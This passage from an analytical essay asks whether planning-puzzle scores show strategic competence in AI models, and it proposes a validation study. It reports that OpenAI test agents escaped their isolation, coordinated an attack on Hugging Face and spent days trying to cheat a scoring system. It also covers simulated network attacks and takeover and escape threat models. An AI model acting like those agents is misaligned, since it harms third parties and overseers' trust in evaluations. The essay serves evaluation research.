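Of the four premises, the claim that a model fails the puzzles goes out of date fastest. Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview within a week of its release in September 2024, and it solved 587 of 600 Blocksworld tasks (98%), compared with 78% for the human participants. It solved only 24% of 110 larger Blocksworld tasks, which had 6 to 20 blocks. On Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 317 of 600 tasks (53%), and Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved 97% of the tasks in a study by La Malfa and colleagues. The two studies marked answers differently, so these Mystery Blocksworld scores are only roughly comparable, but both are far above GPT-4's 4%.

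Baum's article, which relied partly on GPT-4's planning failures, came out in the same year as o1-preview. The puzzles may never have been a good measure of strategy, as someone reassured by the early scores might now argue, but then GPT-4's failures weren't reassuring either. Current models still fail some tasks, but those failures are evidence about the tested models with the tools they had, and GPT-5.4's results show how much a planning program can change a model's results.

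o1-preview was released only 18 months after GPT-4. A government or company reassured by GPT-4's scores in the spring of 2023 would have needed to repeat the tests by the autumn of 2024 and include models with access to planning software.

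## Whether a high score shows strategic competence

Classical planners score about as well on formal planning tasks as the best language models. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat Scorpion Maidu, the best of three classical planners. The other two, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204 of the 360 tasks, and GPT-5 solved 205. Each classical planner ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task in seconds.

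None of these programs has any strategic competence. Scorpion Maidu can't choose a goal, ask for information or allow for an opponent. It would treat delivering parcels and seizing a power station in the same way, as lists of facts to make true. All three programs score highly, so a high score isn't enough to show strategic competence. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well to overtake them at these puzzles, since solving such puzzles is all they can do.

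### A general capability behind the score

One reply is that Scorpion Maidu solves planning tasks because its developers built it for them, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro also writes software, summarises contracts and answers questions about history. Gemini's planning score may therefore come from a broad capability that it would also bring to open-ended work. Similarly, people who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at other mental work too, so a job applicant's arithmetic is slight evidence that they could run a company, though a calculator's is not.

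The large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 fits this reply. Corrêa and colleagues think it probably came from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. If so, the better planning may be a by-product of better reasoning in general, unless that training included many planning puzzles.

Researchers have looked for a broad capability with factor analysis, a statistical method that explains why many scores rise and fall together by assuming a few hidden quantities, or factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes several earlier attempts. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors. The largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the values that a model adjusts during training). In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a related method on 77 models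 and seven benchmarks, and a single dimension captured about 80% of the variation. They could also predict how stronger models would do on other, more complex tasks from weaker models' scores. This is good evidence that success on some tests carries over to others.

Kearns then analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult test questions. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.64. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared.

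None of the 19 tasks requires the model to produce a plan. The closest is probably tracking objects as people swap them, which resembles PlanBench's test of working out the state after a given series of actions. The tests Kearns mentions from the earlier studies, such as mathematics problems and sentence completion, don't require plans either. Planning scores could plausibly follow the same pattern, but Kearns's data can't confirm it.

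### Model size as a rival explanation

Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, which is enough to make scores on different tests correlate. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children aged five to twelve because both increase with age, but shoe size wouldn't help identify which eight-year-olds have the largest vocabularies.

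Model size accounted for just under half of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Something else, perhaps better training data or longer training, also makes some models better than others across tasks.

Kearns's main evidence that the general factor is an illusion comes from an improved statistical model that includes size. In that model, three factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But the model also relates ability to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, rather than the addition of size, seems to have broken up the general factor.

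The sample also limits what the study can show about recent systems. The website that supplied the scores stopped accepting models in March 2025, partly because its tests did not cover newer reasoning and agentic abilities. Many of the models may also be near-copies of each other. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac used the same website but cut its list from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns kept every model with complete results, so the 4,395 models may provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

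### What a planning score adds

Even if a general capability exists, a planning score may add little to what other tests already show. Suppose researchers have three scores for each of many models: planning (x), success in open-ended work (y) and general capability (g). The partial correlation is the correlation between planning and open-ended success among models with the same general capability:

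r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

The product r_xg × r_yg is the correlation that general capability alone would produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planning and open-ended success each correlate at 0.8 with general capability. The product is then 0.64 and the denominator is 0.36.

| Correlation between planning and open-ended success | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
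| 0.50 | −0.39 |
| 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 |

In this example, general capability produces all of the 0.64 correlation, so the planning score would not help to pick out the better strategist among equally capable models. A correlation that high would still look like strong support for the high-score inference. A slightly higher correlation of 0.70 would leave a partial correlation of about 0.17 after controlling for general capability.

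If the ordinary correlation is 0.64, someone who has only a model's planning score can still learn a good deal from it. But governments and AI companies usually know how the model did on dozens of other tests, so for them the partial correlation is the better guide to how much the puzzles add to those results.

A specific link of this size would be hard to detect, because a partial correlation of 0.17 becomes significant at the usual 5% level only with about 140 models. Error in measuring general capability can also make a link appear where none exists. Suppose general capability explains the whole correlation of 0.64, but the measure of it correlates at only 0.7 with each of the other scores. The partial correlation would then be (0.64 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.29, even though the true value is zero.

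### Two research projects

Studies of open-ended work in 2026 test more directly whether capable models are also good strategists. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in character. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to computing power for experiments.

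The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their two papers, but the graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Poor strategy contributed a lot to the failures. In the first project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. In the second, the agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and did not look for a seventh although it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of this kind existed. One grader called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

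Both agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish this from real backtracking. The agents often reran an experiment but never abandoned a whole approach and started again.

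Classical planning doesn't test whether a model can judge if a line of work is worth continuing. A planner may have to undo several moves, but the goal is fixed and a program can check whether the plan reaches it. In research, a weak idea rarely fails outright, so an agent can keep making small improvements to it indefinitely. A model could therefore be excellent at revising a sequence of actions but poor at noticing that it is working on the wrong thing.

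Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. The results were similar, but this agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one.

Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail like this. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The instructions required a paper, so an agent could not just report that it had failed. Some of the core team had also publicly doubted that runaway AI progress is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced how the study was designed and interpreted.

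Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played a complex board game. The models could write notes on what they had learned, but none of them had improved after 30 trials, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks than any other system. This is only one game, but a planning test that supplies every rule in advance does not test this kind of learning from experience.

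### A simulated network attack

Cyberattack tests give more support to the idea that capable models can pursue long plans. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built The Last Ones, an exercise that simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also completed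 a second exercise, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

The exercise is much closer to a strategic problem than Blocksworld. The attack begins with reconnaissance, so the model has to find out what the network contains and use what it learns on one machine to make progress on others. To finish, it has to build up a picture of its situation and keep working towards a distant goal.

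A small gain in reliability could explain the increase from three successes to six without any improvement in strategy. Suppose each step has the same independent chance of success and a single failure ends the attempt. Finishing all 32 steps in 30% of attempts then requires a 96.3% success rate per step, and finishing in 60% requires 98.4%. With only ten attempts each, the difference could also be due to chance.

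AISI's test left out some of the hardest parts of a takeover attempt. People directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network was small and poorly protected, no defenders responded, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. It therefore never had to decide whether a useful step was too conspicuous to risk. AISI plans to add active defences and monitoring, which would test that judgement.

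### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 was an unintended test of coordination outside a simulation. During an OpenAI test of cyber skills, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, including an unreleased one from OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how the agents worked together.

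OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Other agents passed on parts of their work, so 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a task that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed signals for pausing work, vetoing a step and claiming responsibility for a job.

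Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR concludes that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. Strategic competence includes dividing up work and keeping its parts consistent, and these agents did this without anyone designing the organisation for them.

Their goal was much narrower than a takeover. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR believes the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scoring worked.

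Much of the effort also rested on a mistake about how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce answers that matched the expected ones, but they had concluded from a published description of the test that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained their answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not put it in place, so the simple form of cheating would have worked.

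They were therefore better at coordinating and persisting than at working out what situation they were in. The mistake was reasonable, and people make similar ones about rules they have read but not seen applied. A planning benchmark could not have revealed it, because every rule in its problem description is true.

METR's account has gaps. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data also missed some of the communication. Only a minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took part. The incident shows that some groups of agents could organise themselves in this way, but gives little evidence of how often others would.

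### Planning scores for the same models

These results would be more direct evidence of whether a high score shows strategic competence if the models involved had also taken the same planning tests, but few of them had.

| Open-ended work | Models | Planning results |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Neither is among the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested |
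| Board game | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 PDDL tasks |
| Network exercise | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, several others | Corrêa and colleagues tested none of them; three of the others have scores from different studies |
| Hugging Face incident | GPT-5.6 Sol, an unreleased OpenAI model, others | Neither of the two is among the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested |

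The three models with scores from other studies are GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Their scores come from different tests run under different conditions, so ranking the models by them would be meaningless.

### The criterion problem

Even a complete table would leave out the most important outcome, because there has been no AI takeover to check the scores against, and data from one would come too late to be useful.

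Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as running a simulated business, and assume that the results carry over. The assumption is weaker than it may seem. Suppose puzzle scores correlate at 0.7 with success in long projects, and success in long projects correlates at 0.7 with the ability to carry out a takeover. The correlation between puzzle scores and takeover ability must then lie within

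0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51

This range runs from −0.02 to 1. Even with two fairly strong links, puzzle scores and takeover ability can be almost unrelated, because each may depend on a different part of what makes projects succeed. For example, puzzle scores might depend on careful bookkeeping and takeover ability on skill at predicting people.

Uuk and colleagues rated none of their 19 studies highly on whether the results would apply outside the experiment. They suggest that researchers may be unable to responsibly make the substitutes more realistic when testing for the most dangerous properties. A test of whether a system can escape human control is most realistic when the system could really escape. They see this as a limit on the evidence that researchers can collect, not as a sign that systems lack the ability. For autonomous replication, in which a system copies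 itself without help, they found only two studies, which pointed in opposite directions.

Real incidents can provide a partial check on whether a high score shows strategic competence. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence. But incidents depend on opportunity and motive as well as ability, and the people affected may never discover some of them.

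An absence of incidents is just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI describes an argument that Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of its Mythos models. The argument is that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is evidence against the claim that any model with such scores will soon cause a disaster. But it is weak evidence about what GPT-5.5 could do, because the outcome also depends on its safeguards, who used it and how well their targets defended themselves.

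### A feasible validation study

Researchers could still find out whether planning scores predict success at open-ended work that is safe to test. They would have to give the same models a series of planning tasks that depart step by step from the classical assumptions, then check how well the results predict performance on tasks left out of the analysis.

A delivery problem could supply the series. Each level keeps the changes from the levels before it.

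| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (the classical version) | Deliver ten parcels along known roads |
| 1 | Actions can fail | A van sometimes does not start |
| 2 | Some facts are hidden | The model has to find out which roads are open |
| 3 | The world changes by itself | Roads close while the vans are moving |
| 4 | Other agents respond | A rival company competes for the same customers |
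| 5 | The goal is vague | The owner asks for a business that "does well" |

The number of parcels and roads should stay about the same at every level, so that a drop in performance reflects the new feature rather than a bigger problem. From level 1 on, a plan can succeed or fail by chance, so each model needs several runs. At level 5, people would have to judge the results, preferably without knowing which model produced them.

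The same models would also take a set of ordinary tests without any planning, to measure general capability. For the open-ended tasks, researchers could use negotiations, simulated businesses and research projects like those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. They would then make three forecasts of how well each model does on these tasks:

1. One from general capability alone.
2. One from general capability and the classical planning score.
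3. One from general capability and the scores at all six levels.

If the second forecast were no better than the first, a high score on classical puzzles would add nothing to what general tests already show about open-ended work. If only the third were better, the features missing from classical puzzles would matter, and the level at which the forecast began to improve would suggest which ones. If the second were clearly better than the first, the puzzles would deserve more weight as evidence of strategic skill than the counterexample of classical planners suggests.

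The forecasts could follow the method in Kearns's thesis. For each of 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted a prediction to the weakest 80% of results on the task, and tested it on the strongest 20%. Predicting from weaker results to stronger ones is the right direction for judging risk, because the systems of most concern will be stronger than any that researchers have tested.

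The average squared prediction error over the 19 tasks was 3.56 with size alone and 1.16 with Kearns's estimates of capability. But it ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 for questions about the timing of events. A method with a good average can still fail badly on one task, so researchers should report the error for each open-ended task.

A study could realistically include forty models, but a partial correlation would then have to reach about 0.32 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a weak specific link. The models should also come from many developers, because ten versions of one model provide little more information than a single version.

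The open-ended tasks would be the main expense. If 40 models each attempted two research projects three times, at the $3,000 per attempt that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, the attempts would cost $720,000 and experts would have 240 papers to grade. A cheaper study could rely mainly on simulated businesses, which a program can score, and reserve the research projects for a few models with similar general capability but very different planning scores.

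Correlations would still not show whether practicing puzzles makes a model a better strategist. To test this, researchers could train one copy of an openly available model on planning puzzles and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then give both the open-ended tasks. If the first copy solved far more puzzles but ran its business no better, its high score would reflect the puzzle training rather than better strategy. Repeating the experiment with other models would show whether this is typical.

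The study would also need people to check how each result came about. In July, the agents at OpenAI spent days working to deceive an automatic scoring system. A model that did the same here might get the highest business score without selling anything, and the score would then measure a kind of strategic skill the researchers didn't mean to test.
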